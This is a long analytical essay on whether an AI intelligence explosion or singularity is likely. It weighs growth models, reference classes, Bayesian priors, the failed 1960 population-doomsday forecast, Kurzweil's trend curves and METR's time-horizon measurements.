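In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini also want more evidence, but they think the proportionality thesis is less outlandish than it looks. It could hold even if a more intelligent system helped only indirectly, by giving human engineers an idea for improving a different system, and even if the improvement took years of trial and error. The thesis also needs to hold only for enough steps to reach a machine far more intelligent than humans.

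Even if the thesis is false, the sceptic may still be wrong. Suppose a series of gains in intelligence starts with 10 percent. If each gain is half the one before, as in Chalmers's example, the total gain levels off at about 21 percent. If each gain is 95 percent as large as the one before, intelligence ends up about seven times as high as it began. At 98 percent, it ends up about 130 times as high. Returns diminish in all three cases, so showing that they diminish doesn't settle the question unless someone also measures how fast. Bales and colleagues conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case. That seems right about this exchange, because Thorstad has shown that Chalmers's evidence is thin but overestimates what Chalmers's conclusion requires.

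Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is more complicated. The speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals "optimization power", the skilled effort put into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence halves recalcitrance, growth is hyperbolic.

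Bostrom suggests reasons why recalcitrance might fall or at least stay low, and Thorstad finds several of them plausible but too modest. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation to make it run faster, but Bostrom concedes that these improvements may soon bring diminishing returns. An AI could read the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has access to its contents. Better hardware will help, as it has for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Other suggestions, such as a single clever insight that produces superintelligence in one leap, seem to Thorstad to restate the hope they are meant to support.

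The remaining argument is historical. Bostrom supposes that computer systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort going into them stayed roughly constant, which would mean that recalcitrance has been falling as the hyperbolic model requires. Thorstad answers that effort rose eighteenfold and that capacity isn't the same as intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, even for hardware.

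The first half of this answer doesn't work, because Bloom and colleagues measured the effort needed for each *doubling*, while recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional *unit*. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they rose about three-million-fold. Annual research effort rose eighteenfold, so the effort behind each additional transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. With that decline, Bostrom's equation still gives hyperbolic growth if effort is proportional to capability.

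The second half of the answer is much better. If intelligence goes up by one step with each doubling of hardware, each step has become harder, and Bostrom's model yields growth slower than exponential. So the historical argument depends on how intelligence relates to hardware, and Bostrom offers no independent evidence about that. Thorstad has the better argument on this point, though mostly for this reason rather than because of the eighteenfold rise.

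### A weaker hypothesis and a growth model

*Rebooting the singularity* was written by Tom Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who also co-wrote the survey just mentioned. One of its two replies to criticisms like Thorstad's is to defend a weaker claim. Davidson and Kirk-Giannini separate a strong version of the hypothesis, with the sustained acceleration that Thorstad attacks, from a weak version, in which AI that can contribute to AI research sets off a period of rapid progress. They think the weak version has better arguments behind it, faces weaker objections, and is nearly as worrying for safety. Similarly, the abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but describes as credible the idea that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

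The weak version must be at least as probable as the strong one, because the strong version would also involve a period of rapid progress. Most of Thorstad's obstacles also pose little problem for the weak version. A bottleneck that caps the speed-up at tenfold, or a physical limit some way above human ability, would rule out the strong version but not the weak one.

But the weak version also predicts less, and Thorstad had already argued that a weaker hypothesis makes the case for catastrophe harder to make. If powerful AI emerges more slowly, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to react, so it is less clear that one system could dominate the world. If the systems are less powerful, anyone predicting catastrophe must show that they could destroy humanity, not merely cause financial disasters or misfire weapons. And if the danger is further off, safety research done today may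 not apply to the machines that eventually arrive.

A short burst of progress that begins soon would avoid the last of these difficulties and part of the first, but not the second. Retreating to a weak version therefore answers the objection that the hypothesis is extraordinary, but calling that version "nearly as worrying" needs an argument about what the resulting systems could do. Defenders also need to say how much progress the weak version requires, and in how short a time, because otherwise almost any good decade for AI would confirm it.

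The other reply defends strong growth directly, with a mathematical model in which ideas do get harder to find. Its main assumption is that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the effective computing power available to run them. Better software allows more researchers to run on the same chips, and they then improve the software further. Each doubling of the software's efficiency takes more research than the last, but it also doubles the number of researchers. Progress therefore speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it takes more than twice as much.

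Spread over 43 years of doublings every two years, the eighteenfold figure implies that each doubling of transistor counts took only about 14 percent more research than the last. If the researchers had been programs whose number doubled each time transistor counts did, each doubling would have taken about 57 percent as long as the one before. Thorstad was therefore wrong to write in a blog post that the pace must steadily slow if each doubling is harder than the last. He doesn't make that claim in the published paper, where he treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt and acknowledges that some defenders build them into their models.

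Chips are a generous example, because better chip designs don't make factories faster to build. Factories matter less for software, and the numbers there are closer to the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress. One estimate that Davidson and Kirk-Giannini cite has a 90 percent interval of 0.82 to 2.42 in their units, where values above 1 mean acceleration. That means each doubling would need between 1.3 and 2.3 times as much research as the last. The data they rely on are therefore compatible with progress either speeding up or slowing down.

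The assumption about researchers has drawn the sharpest criticism. One objection is that identical copies share the same blind spots. A critic also pointed out that doubling the time an AI model spends on a problem does not double the quality of its answer. Kirk-Giannini replies that copies would work on many tasks in parallel, so the accuracy of one answer is the wrong comparison. He imagines duplicating a talented engineer called Ava. A company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates, whereas the thousandth Ava is as good as the first. This is a fair point about hiring, but it doesn't answer the objection that all the copies would overlook the same mistake.

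*When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) has since extended this kind of model to several sectors whose discoveries help one another. In this model, automation offsets diminishing returns within a sector and strengthens the spillovers between sectors.

The growth model shows that "ideas get harder to find" doesn't by itself imply "no explosion". It can't show that an explosion is likely, because the result depends on measured quantities that are still uncertain and on an assumption about AI researchers that nobody has tested at scale. The model therefore removes a reason for setting a very low prior but gives little reason for setting a high one.

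### Is acceleration extraordinary?

Other critics accept Thorstad's rule about evidence but deny that it applies here. In some reconstructions of economic history, including David Roodman's from 2020, world output has grown hyperbolically over the very long run, with growth speeding up as the world became richer and more populous. If so, these critics say, further acceleration would continue one of the most robust patterns in world history, and the extraordinary claim would be that growth will stay at a few percent a year.

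Sceptics usually answer that Thorstad's paper concerns the intelligence of machines, not the economy. They also read economic history differently, as a series of shifts from slower to faster modes of growth, with exponential growth within the fastest mode so far. A country that grows at 10 percent a year, as China did in the 2000s, has a higher growth rate than before, but that rate isn't still rising.

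The economic point is still relevant because technology drives long-run growth. Anyone who thinks the economy is fairly likely to grow tenfold within a decade (about 26 percent a year) shouldn't find very capable AI much more surprising than that. But machines might take over most human work without being able to outwit us, so even if explosive growth is likely, the singularity hypothesis Thorstad criticizes may be less likely.

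The historical record can't settle the prior on its own either. Past hyperbolic growth can be used to argue that acceleration will continue, or that it must eventually end because no hyperbola can continue forever in a finite world. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) adds that inferring a coming slowdown from such data is very tricky. Versions of the models that move in discrete steps, as real systems usually do, never reach infinity.

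Davidson had earlier considered whether such claims are extraordinary, in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had put the probability of transformative AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100, and Davidson asked whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss such high numbers. Economics would give such a reason if past growth were good evidence that the world economy will keep growing at around 3 percent a year until 2100. He concluded that economic considerations do not justify dismissing the possibility. This is a useful reply to anyone whose prior is close to zero, but it doesn't meet Thorstad's burden, which requires more than showing that existing evidence fails to rule the hypothesis out.

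So the critics are right that whether a claim is "extraordinary" depends on what it is compared with. Acceleration is unusual compared with the past century, but much less so compared with the past ten thousand years.

### The reference class problem

Choosing a comparison is a general difficulty in probability that philosophers have studied since the nineteenth century. An insurer estimating the chance that a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis will live to 61 can look at Englishmen, at men of 50 or at people with tuberculosis. The man belongs to all three groups, and each gives a different frequency. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every account of probability that gives real guidance faces some version of this problem, including accounts that treat probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief rather than frequencies.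 A Bayesian who calls the number a prior therefore still faces it.

A singularity has at least three plausible reference classes: earlier technologies, earlier transformations of the economy, and earlier announcements that the world was about to change beyond recognition. The table gives rough priors from each. Where the record contains no successes, the table uses Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. This keeps an event from getting a probability of zero merely because it hasn't happened yet. The last column shows the effect of evidence that is ten times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

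| Reference class | Record | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major technologies, short list | 0 of 4 set off explosive growth | 17% | 67% |
| Major technologies, long list | 0 of 100 | 1% | 9% |
| Economic transitions, by calendar | 2 in 12,000 years | just under 2% a century | 14% |
| Economic transitions, by growth | 1 for every ten doublings of output | 35% a century | 84% |
| Dated singularity forecasts | 0 of 3 | 20% | 71% |
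| Prophecies of a transformed world | 0 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The short list of technologies is electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers. All four changed daily life, and none visibly set off explosive growth. Adding lesser inventions to the list lowers the prior but provides no evidence about AI. A defender of a singularity hypothesis will say that none of these technologies belongs on the list, because none could do research. A sceptic can point out that computers have helped to design better computers for decades.

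The two economic transitions, the arrival of farming and the industrial revolution, are very rare when measured in years. But the economy now grows far more in a century than it did in a thousand years of farming. Suppose, for illustration, that a transition comes once every ten doublings of output. At 3 percent growth, a century contains about four doublings, and the prior probability of a transition in that century rises to roughly a third. Both estimates rest on the same two events, which are too few to justify much confidence in either.

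Failed forecasts look like the sceptic's best reference class, but the three here are too few to support a low prior, as the table shows. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century. A famous 1960 model, which Thorstad cites, had the human population becoming infinite by 2026. Another calculation put a singularity in income per head at 2005, a date that *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* says looks accurate only because the 2008 financial crisis happened to follow. To get a low prior, a sceptic has to add religious prophecies, which have a long and consistently bad record but rest on no testable mechanism. The class could also include scientific predictions of a self-amplifying process, and it would then contain a success, since Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and a reactor ran in 1942.

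None of these classes is the single right one, and they concern different outcomes, since an economic transition need not involve machines far more intelligent than people. It is reasonable to spread one's confidence across several classes. Someone who gives half the weight to the long list of technologies and half to transitions measured by growth gets a prior of about 18 percent, nearly all of it from the higher figure. A sceptic who defends a prior far below 1 percent has to be almost certain that all the more favourable classes are irrelevant.

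### Allowing for flawed arguments

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a related point about arguments in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were interested in very small risks with very high stakes, such as the suggestion that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth. When an argument yields a probability of one in a billion, that number holds only if the argument is sound, and scientific arguments turn out to be flawed far more often than once in a billion. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or somebody may slip in the calculation. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

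*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

The vertical bar means "given". People tend to leave out the second half of the formula, which covers the case in which the argument fails.

A sceptic might give a strong singularity a probability of 0.1 percent if Thorstad's reasoning about the obstacles to it is sound, and 10 percent if it is not. If the sceptic is 90 percent sure that the reasoning is sound, the overall probability is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1.1 percent. This is about eleven times the original estimate of 0.1 percent, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the reasoning is wrong. Even a sceptic who was 99 percent sure of the reasoning would have to double the original estimate to about 0.2 percent.

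A defender's growth model might imply a 90 percent probability of explosion, assuming that AI copies can replace human researchers and that no bottleneck prevents it. If the defender is 50 percent sure that these assumptions hold, and puts the probability at 1 percent if they don't, the overall probability is about 46 percent. If the defender is only 10 percent sure of the assumptions, it drops to about 10 percent.

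The correction pulls both estimates towards what the person would believe without the argument. It multiplies the sceptic's estimate and lowers the defender's, but it doesn't automatically favour the hypothesis. If the sceptic's fallback had also been one in a thousand, the sceptic's estimate wouldn't have changed. The formula can't turn a groundless prophecy into a serious risk for the same reason. Even if the argument against the prophecy fails, there is still nothing in its favour. Choosing the fallback also means choosing a reference class again, so the two problems have to be addressed together.

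The sceptic who ends at 1.1 percent can still ask for a good deal of evidence, since it would take a likelihood ratio of about 90 to make the odds even. If the sceptic dropped the allowance for error and went back to one in a thousand, the required ratio would rise to 999.

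## Can a singularity be dated by extending a trend?

A long trend looks like evidence that could raise a low prior. If a quantity has followed an accelerating curve for centuries, the curve can be extended to the date at which it reaches infinity. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois did this for world population. Their date, Friday 13 November 2026, has now passed, so their forecast can be checked against 66 years of later population counts.

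### An infinite population by 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve that fitted them best was:

*N = 179 billion / (2026.9 − t)⁰·⁹⁹*

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is almost a simple hyperbola, and the population doubles whenever the time left before 2026.9 halves. (The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but its formula gives 0.503.) The estimates were typically about 7 percent off the curve.

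The predicted date, 13 November 2026, had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the choice of day was a joke, since 13 November was Heinz von Foerster's birthday.

Von Foerster and colleagues also proposed a mechanism for the curve. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people, because they can communicate, form coalitions instead, and that in the limit humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is better at overcoming hazards and improving living conditions, so births minus deaths per person, which the paper calls productivity, should rise as the population grows. The fitted equation is *dN/dt = a₀N²·⁰¹*,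 where *a₀* is a constant, so a population twice as large grows at about twice the percentage rate.

All 24 data points are counts of people, and none measures communication, so a good fit supported the curve but provided hardly any evidence for the explanation.

The three authors were confident about extending the curve. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last observation. But that is 4 percent of the calendar since the year 0. Measured in doublings, the extrapolation was far larger, because on their curve the population had doubled about five times in nearly twenty centuries and would now have to double infinitely many times in 68 years. Extended backward, the curve puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long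 before the universe existed.

It is harder to say how seriously von Foerster and his colleagues meant the date. In 1962 they published a note in *Science*, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what would happen under stated conditions, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection, that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two millennia. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster did not really expect infinity and wanted to draw attention to the need for birth control. The 1960 paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the population steady, for instance by heavily taxing families with more than two children.

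But the paper also goes beyond a projection. It concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, and it refers to predicting doomsday to within about ten years. If a projection fails, we learn only that its conditions did not hold. Anyone who uses a trend to argue that a singularity is coming needs a forecast, and has to accept that the forecast can be wrong.

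### When could anyone have noticed?

For a long time the formula did well. In *Papers on World Population*, Stuart Umpleby lists two later checks published in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Both found the population on or ahead of schedule. In 1975 the formula gave 3.6 billion people, and there were about 4.1 billion. By 2000 the formula was too high, giving 6.9 billion when there were 6.1 billion. For 2020 it gave about 26 billion, and there were 7.8 billion. In November 2026, when the formula predicted an infinite population, there were about 8.3 billion people.

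The checks compared population totals, but a hyperbolic trend also requires growth rates to keep rising, and that part of the forecast failed much earlier. The table compares growth between the years when the population passed each new billion.

| Year | Population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual growth since previous row | Growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | | |
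| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 | 33% | 26% |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 25% | 32% |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.6 | 20% | 43% |
| 2011 | 7 | 11.6 | 17% | 74% |
| 2022 | 8 | 37 | 14% | 221% |

Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, when the formula required only 1.7 percent. Growth fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s, but the unusually fast growth of the 1960s had put the population ahead of the curve, and it stayed ahead until about 1994. By 1987 the curve required about 2.5 percent a year, but growth had averaged about 1.7 percent since 1974. Even a doomsday in 2032, at the late end of the margin of error, would have required about 2.2 percent.

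A careful observer could therefore have suspected the failure in the late 1970s and been fairly sure of it by 1987, the year of the second favourable check. In August 1987, *The day the world population reached five billion* reported that world population growth was slowing, although it projected that growth would continue for about another century. By 2010 the failure was visible in the population totals as well as the growth rates. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, added the data since 1960 and found that they no longer supported the model.

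Women can have only so many children, and even the fastest-growing countries have rarely sustained population growth above about 4 percent a year through births alone. The formula's growth rate passes 4 percent in 2002. So anyone could have known in 1960, without new data, that the curve would stop fitting at least 24 years before the forecast date, though not how much earlier.

### Fitting the curve again

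Later population data still allowed people to fit new singularities. In *The Population Explosion*, Deakin (2012) fitted a curve to seven milestones, from one billion people in 1804 to seven billion in 2011, and got a doomsday in 2032. An ordinary exponential fitted almost as well, with a correlation of 0.964 against 0.979. Deakin did not take the difference seriously, because the doomsday curve had three adjustable numbers and the exponential only two. Yet for 2026 the exponential gives about 7 billion people and the doomsday curve about 17 billion.

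Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used a clearer test, plotting 1/*N* against time. If *N* grows hyperbolically, 1/*N* falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date of the singularity. The data from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, but after 2000 the points bend upwards, away from zero.

The rest of the data support the 1960 paper less well. Yakovenko finds that population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, then somewhat faster than exponentially until about 1700, when growth switched to a much steeper curve. The curve for the period before 1700 has a singularity in the year 3130. On these data, someone who fitted the trend around 1700 would have predicted a date more than a thousand years after the one that later fits gave. This undermines the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I,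 which depends on one curve holding for all of history.

Even with data on nearly the whole curve, we can't date its end precisely. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whose work Yakovenko reviews, fitted curves with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 to data up to 2000. All three fit decently, because a small change in the exponent made up for a change in the date.

Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Its estimate for 2026 is already above 8.23 billion, though its figures tend to run slightly higher than the World Bank figures Yakovenko used. The growth rate is a better test, as it was for the original formula. Yakovenko's equation implies growth of about 0.4 percent in 2026, while the UN estimates a little over 0.8 percent. So the corrected curve also seems to be going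 wrong, this time by slowing down too soon.

### Did the mechanism fail, or only the curve?

The 1960 paper proposes that a larger population of people who communicate produces better technology and living conditions, and that better living conditions increase the population. It connects these two claims by treating productivity, meaning births minus deaths per person, as a reflection of the standard of living.

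The second link failed because, as countries grew richer, couples chose to have fewer children than they could afford. Birth rates fell furthest in some of the richest and best-connected societies. The mechanism as stated was therefore wrong, not just the numbers put into it. The first link is hardly affected, since people kept inventing things after they began having smaller families.

The blogger Scott Alexander built an argument on this distinction in an essay that the SSC Podcast (2019) recorded, and credited most of the good ideas in it to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. For most of history, a richer society could feed more people, some of whom made discoveries that made it richer still. Once wealth stopped producing more people, the loop was broken. Industry replaced some of the missing labour with machines, but a tractor can't invent a better tractor. On this account, the world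 economy stopped accelerating around 1960 for the same reason as the population. (For population that date is a little early, since its growth rate peaked in 1968.)

Alexander then suggests that AI could restore the loop. If money can buy computers that do research, wealth will again produce more researchers, and hyperbolic growth could resume until something else stops it. The AI would not need to be much more intelligent than people.

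The argument explains both the long acceleration and its end, which a fitted curve cannot do. But it was made after the event, and it keeps the general idea by attributing the failure to one link. That is legitimate if the repaired version makes a new prediction that could turn out false. This one does, because it implies that growth should speed up once AI can do most research and people can buy more AI with the proceeds. It does not specify how fast discoveries would have to pay for additional researchers, which depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

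The population curve can't tell us which explanation is right. Yakovenko attributes the fast growth after 1700 to fossil fuels. More people extract more fuel, and more fuel supports more people, which leads to the same equation as Alexander's loop of people and ideas. Yakovenko also shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000, but Alexander's loop would have produced the same correlation, since inventive and growing populations burned more coal. If fuel was the driving force, AI researchers would not necessarily restart the fast growth.

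### One hyperbola or several exponentials?

Most modern arguments from history use economic output instead of population. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a model to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman's main improvement on the 1960 method was to include chance. Shocks such as plagues and wars push output off its path, and growth continues from the new level. The model therefore gives a range of possible futures, and Roodman could use it to assess how surprising each period was given the history before it. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted, and growth in recent decades has been slower.

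In the fitted model, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman does not believe output can become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that the model leaves something out. A version with natural resources can end in collapse instead of explosion. Roodman concludes that long-run growth looks unstable, which is a weaker claim than predicting a date.

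The date can be checked the same way as the population forecast. Leaving out the random shocks, a curve of this shape that reaches infinity in 2047 implies that the world economy was growing at roughly 6.5 percent a year in 2019. It was actually growing at about 3 percent. If we keep the shape of the curve but start from the actual growth rate, it reaches infinity in about 2080. If growth stays at 3 percent for another twenty years before the acceleration resumes, the date moves to about 2100. The predicted date therefore changes by decades depending on whether one trusts the long curve or recent growth.

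The model's output trend also should not count as evidence separate from the population trend. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so economic historians estimate early output largely by multiplying population by an income per person close to subsistence. For most of its length, the output series is therefore the population series in different units, and it accelerates for the same reason.

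In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson instead interpreted similar data as a series of jumps from one steady growth rate to a much faster one. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial period. Growth sped up about 280-fold with the move to farming and about 60-fold with the move to industry.

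If a third jump fell within the same range, an economy that doubles every 15 years would then double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's estimate of a week to a month is shorter, mainly because some of his fits put the industrial mode's doubling time well below 15 years. Hanson also noted that farming and hunting each lasted a similar number of doublings, and that industry has now had about as many. A new mode could therefore begin this century.

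Half a century without accelerating growth is mildly surprising under Roodman's model and counts against his curve. Hanson's model predicts this in the middle of a mode, so it counts neither for nor against a coming jump. That makes Hanson's account harder to refute by waiting, but it also has less to support it. Hanson estimates the size of the next jump from two earlier ones, which had very different causes, and nothing in the model explains why there should be a third. He has suggested that machine intelligence might cause it, but he bases this on economic reasoning about machines, not on the fitted modes.

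With data this rough, a series of steps and a smooth hyperbola can fit about equally well. If each step is higher and shorter than the last, a smooth curve will run through them. The choice between the models matters mostly at the end of the trend, which is what forecasters want to predict.

### Kurzweil's curves and Modis's objection

Ray Kurzweil's forecast rests on two kinds of graph. One plots the computing power that $1,000 buys, from mechanical calculators around 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to modern chips. On a logarithmic scale the points curve upwards, so growth has been somewhat faster than exponential. From this Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, the year when he expected newly created machine intelligence to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

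Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by picking a threshold and calculating when the curve would cross it, whereas the date in the population case is when the curve becomes infinite. An advantage of his method is that a badly chosen threshold changes the date little. If computing power doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times higher delays the date by only ten years. The method's weakness is its assumption that a billion times as much computing amounts to a billion times as much intelligence. If that assumption is false, 2045 could be wrong even if Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power are correct.

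The other graph covers the whole history of life and technology. Kurzweil took lists of milestones, such as the first cells, the first mammals, writing and the computer, and plotted the time between each milestone and the one before. The gaps shrink steadily toward the present, and on logarithmic axes they form a nearly straight line.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who assembled many of these lists for a 2002 article, became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. Modis argues that growth in nature follows S-shaped curves. When he fitted an S-curve and an exponential to the milestones, they fit about equally well. On the S-curve, the fastest change in history occurs close to the present, so milestones should now start to come further apart. Under the exponential, several more events as important as the internet would have occurred within the first two decades of this century.

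Kurzweil answers the general point about S-curves by arguing that new technologies succeed old ones, as transistors did when vacuum tubes reached their limits. Modis replies that the whole succession must have a ceiling too. Both can be right, because the ceiling may be too far away to matter this century. Modis's rule that growth eventually slows does not show when it will slow, and the past succession of technologies does not guarantee that the next one will arrive on time.

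A more serious problem is how people choose the milestones. People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so a list might include the printing press, the telephone and the web but cover hundreds of thousands of years of stone tools in one entry. If the gaps between the chosen events are roughly proportional to how long ago they happened, the graph will be a straight line that converges on the present, whatever the true pace of change. Someone making such a list in 1500 would probably have found that history was speeding up towards 1500. Collecting more lists from the same period can't rule this out, because the people who wrote them share the same viewpoint.

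The two forecasts are also hard to score, even though the first two decades of the century are over. A defender of the exponential could name smartphones, gene editing and large language models as the missing milestones, and a critic could reply that none of them ranks with the origin of writing. Without a rule for what counts as a milestone, the graph cannot be shown to be wrong.

### METR's time horizon

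The trend that people now extend most often avoids several of these faults. It covers AI directly and has explicit units, and researchers collect the data under rules they set beforehand. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, introduced it in March 2025. Its researchers gave the same tasks to skilled people and to AI models. Most of the tasks involved programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and ranged from a few seconds of work to many hours.

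The researchers timed the people and recorded whether each model succeeded. For each model, they then fitted a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A model with a one-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be only minutes.

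The horizon grew from a few seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, doubling about every seven months. Progress then seemed to quicken. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take people more than eight hours. Using the new collection, it estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023, compared with about every 5.4 months on the old one. Changing the tasks alone therefore shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

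METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval is wide because the model succeeded on most of the tasks, and METR had few that were long enough to show where it would start to fail. Here the test's ceiling makes the result uncertain instead of making progress look slower.

A trend can be extended to estimate when AI will handle tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching that from 14.5 hours takes about seven doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, AI would get there in late summer 2028, and at seven months, in spring 2030. Allowing for the interval around the starting point widens the range to between autumn 2027 and the beginning of 2031. If the trend continues, that is a fairly narrow range for a forecast of so large a change.

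Requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent delays when models reach a given horizon by only ten to sixteen months. In the original study, the stricter requirement made horizons about five times shorter, which is a little over two doublings. Some jobs need a success rate of 99 percent or more, but METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at that level.

The differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work matter more. Software can check most of the answers, the instructions are complete, and the tasks require little knowledge of a particular company or project. METR's researchers examined code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for real open-source projects and found that 38 percent of the attempts passed the automatic tests, but none was ready to use without further work. The horizon on ordinary, messy work may be much shorter than on METR's tasks. If it grows at the same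 rate, the projected dates would be a few years later at most. If it grows more slowly, they could be much later, and the main trend doesn't show which is the case.

The trend also depends on rapid growth in the computing power and money that developers put into AI, which can't continue at the same rate forever. If that growth slowed, the doubling time would probably lengthen, just as population growth slowed when families became smaller. But AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time.

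For the horizon to become infinite by some date, each doubling has to be quicker than the last, because a constant doubling time, however short, keeps the horizon finite. Suppose the first doubling after February 2026 takes 4.3 months and every later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 43 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. With a constant doubling time, the horizon on that date would be about 15,000 hours, or a little over seven working years.

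The doubling time has fallen once, from seven months to about four, and part of that fall may come from the choice of tasks. This doesn't show that it will keep falling. The sensible test is to watch the growth rate itself, which would have exposed the population forecast as wrong by the 1980s. The test would take time, because after three doublings the accelerating curve in the example would be only about five weeks ahead of the steady one, while the interval around the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 spans four doublings, or about 17 months of progress.

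## What conditions would make self-improvement explosive?

Time horizons can't yet show whether AI is speeding up its own development, because an accelerating curve and a steady one look much the same at first. Economists instead write equations for how research produces progress, add AI to the research workforce, and work out which quantities determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

### The Jones model of research

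Most of this work starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of researchers, technology improves at the speed

*dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*

The constant δ sets how productive each researcher is. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 62 percent faster. β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as advanced, the same researchers add twice as much to it each year, but its percentage growth is halved.

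The exponent 1 − β is an elasticity, the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises when the stock of existing ideas rises by 1 percent. The growth rate is the flow divided by the stock. If the elasticity is below 1, the flow rises by a smaller percentage than the stock, and growth slows toward zero. If it is exactly 1, both rise by the same percentage and growth is exponential. If it is above 1, growth accelerates even without more researchers.

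Cunningham and colleagues note that this elasticity is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. A fixed number of researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to the growing number of people available to do research.

The table shows how much the elasticity matters. In each column, technology starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

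| Years | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |
| 4.5 | 31 | 140 | 5.6 billion |

A thousandfold gain takes about 13.6 years at an elasticity of 0.8, 6.3 years at 1 and 3.4 years at 1.2. Only the curve for 1.2 reaches infinity, after about 4.6 years. After one year, though, the fastest curve is less than 30 percent ahead of the slowest, which is well within the error of most attempts to measure AI progress.

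### Adding AI to the researchers

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and *A* is the efficiency of their software. *Rebooting the singularity* assumes that the number of researchers then rises in proportion to *A*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that, in this case, the total elasticity becomes 1 + λ − β.

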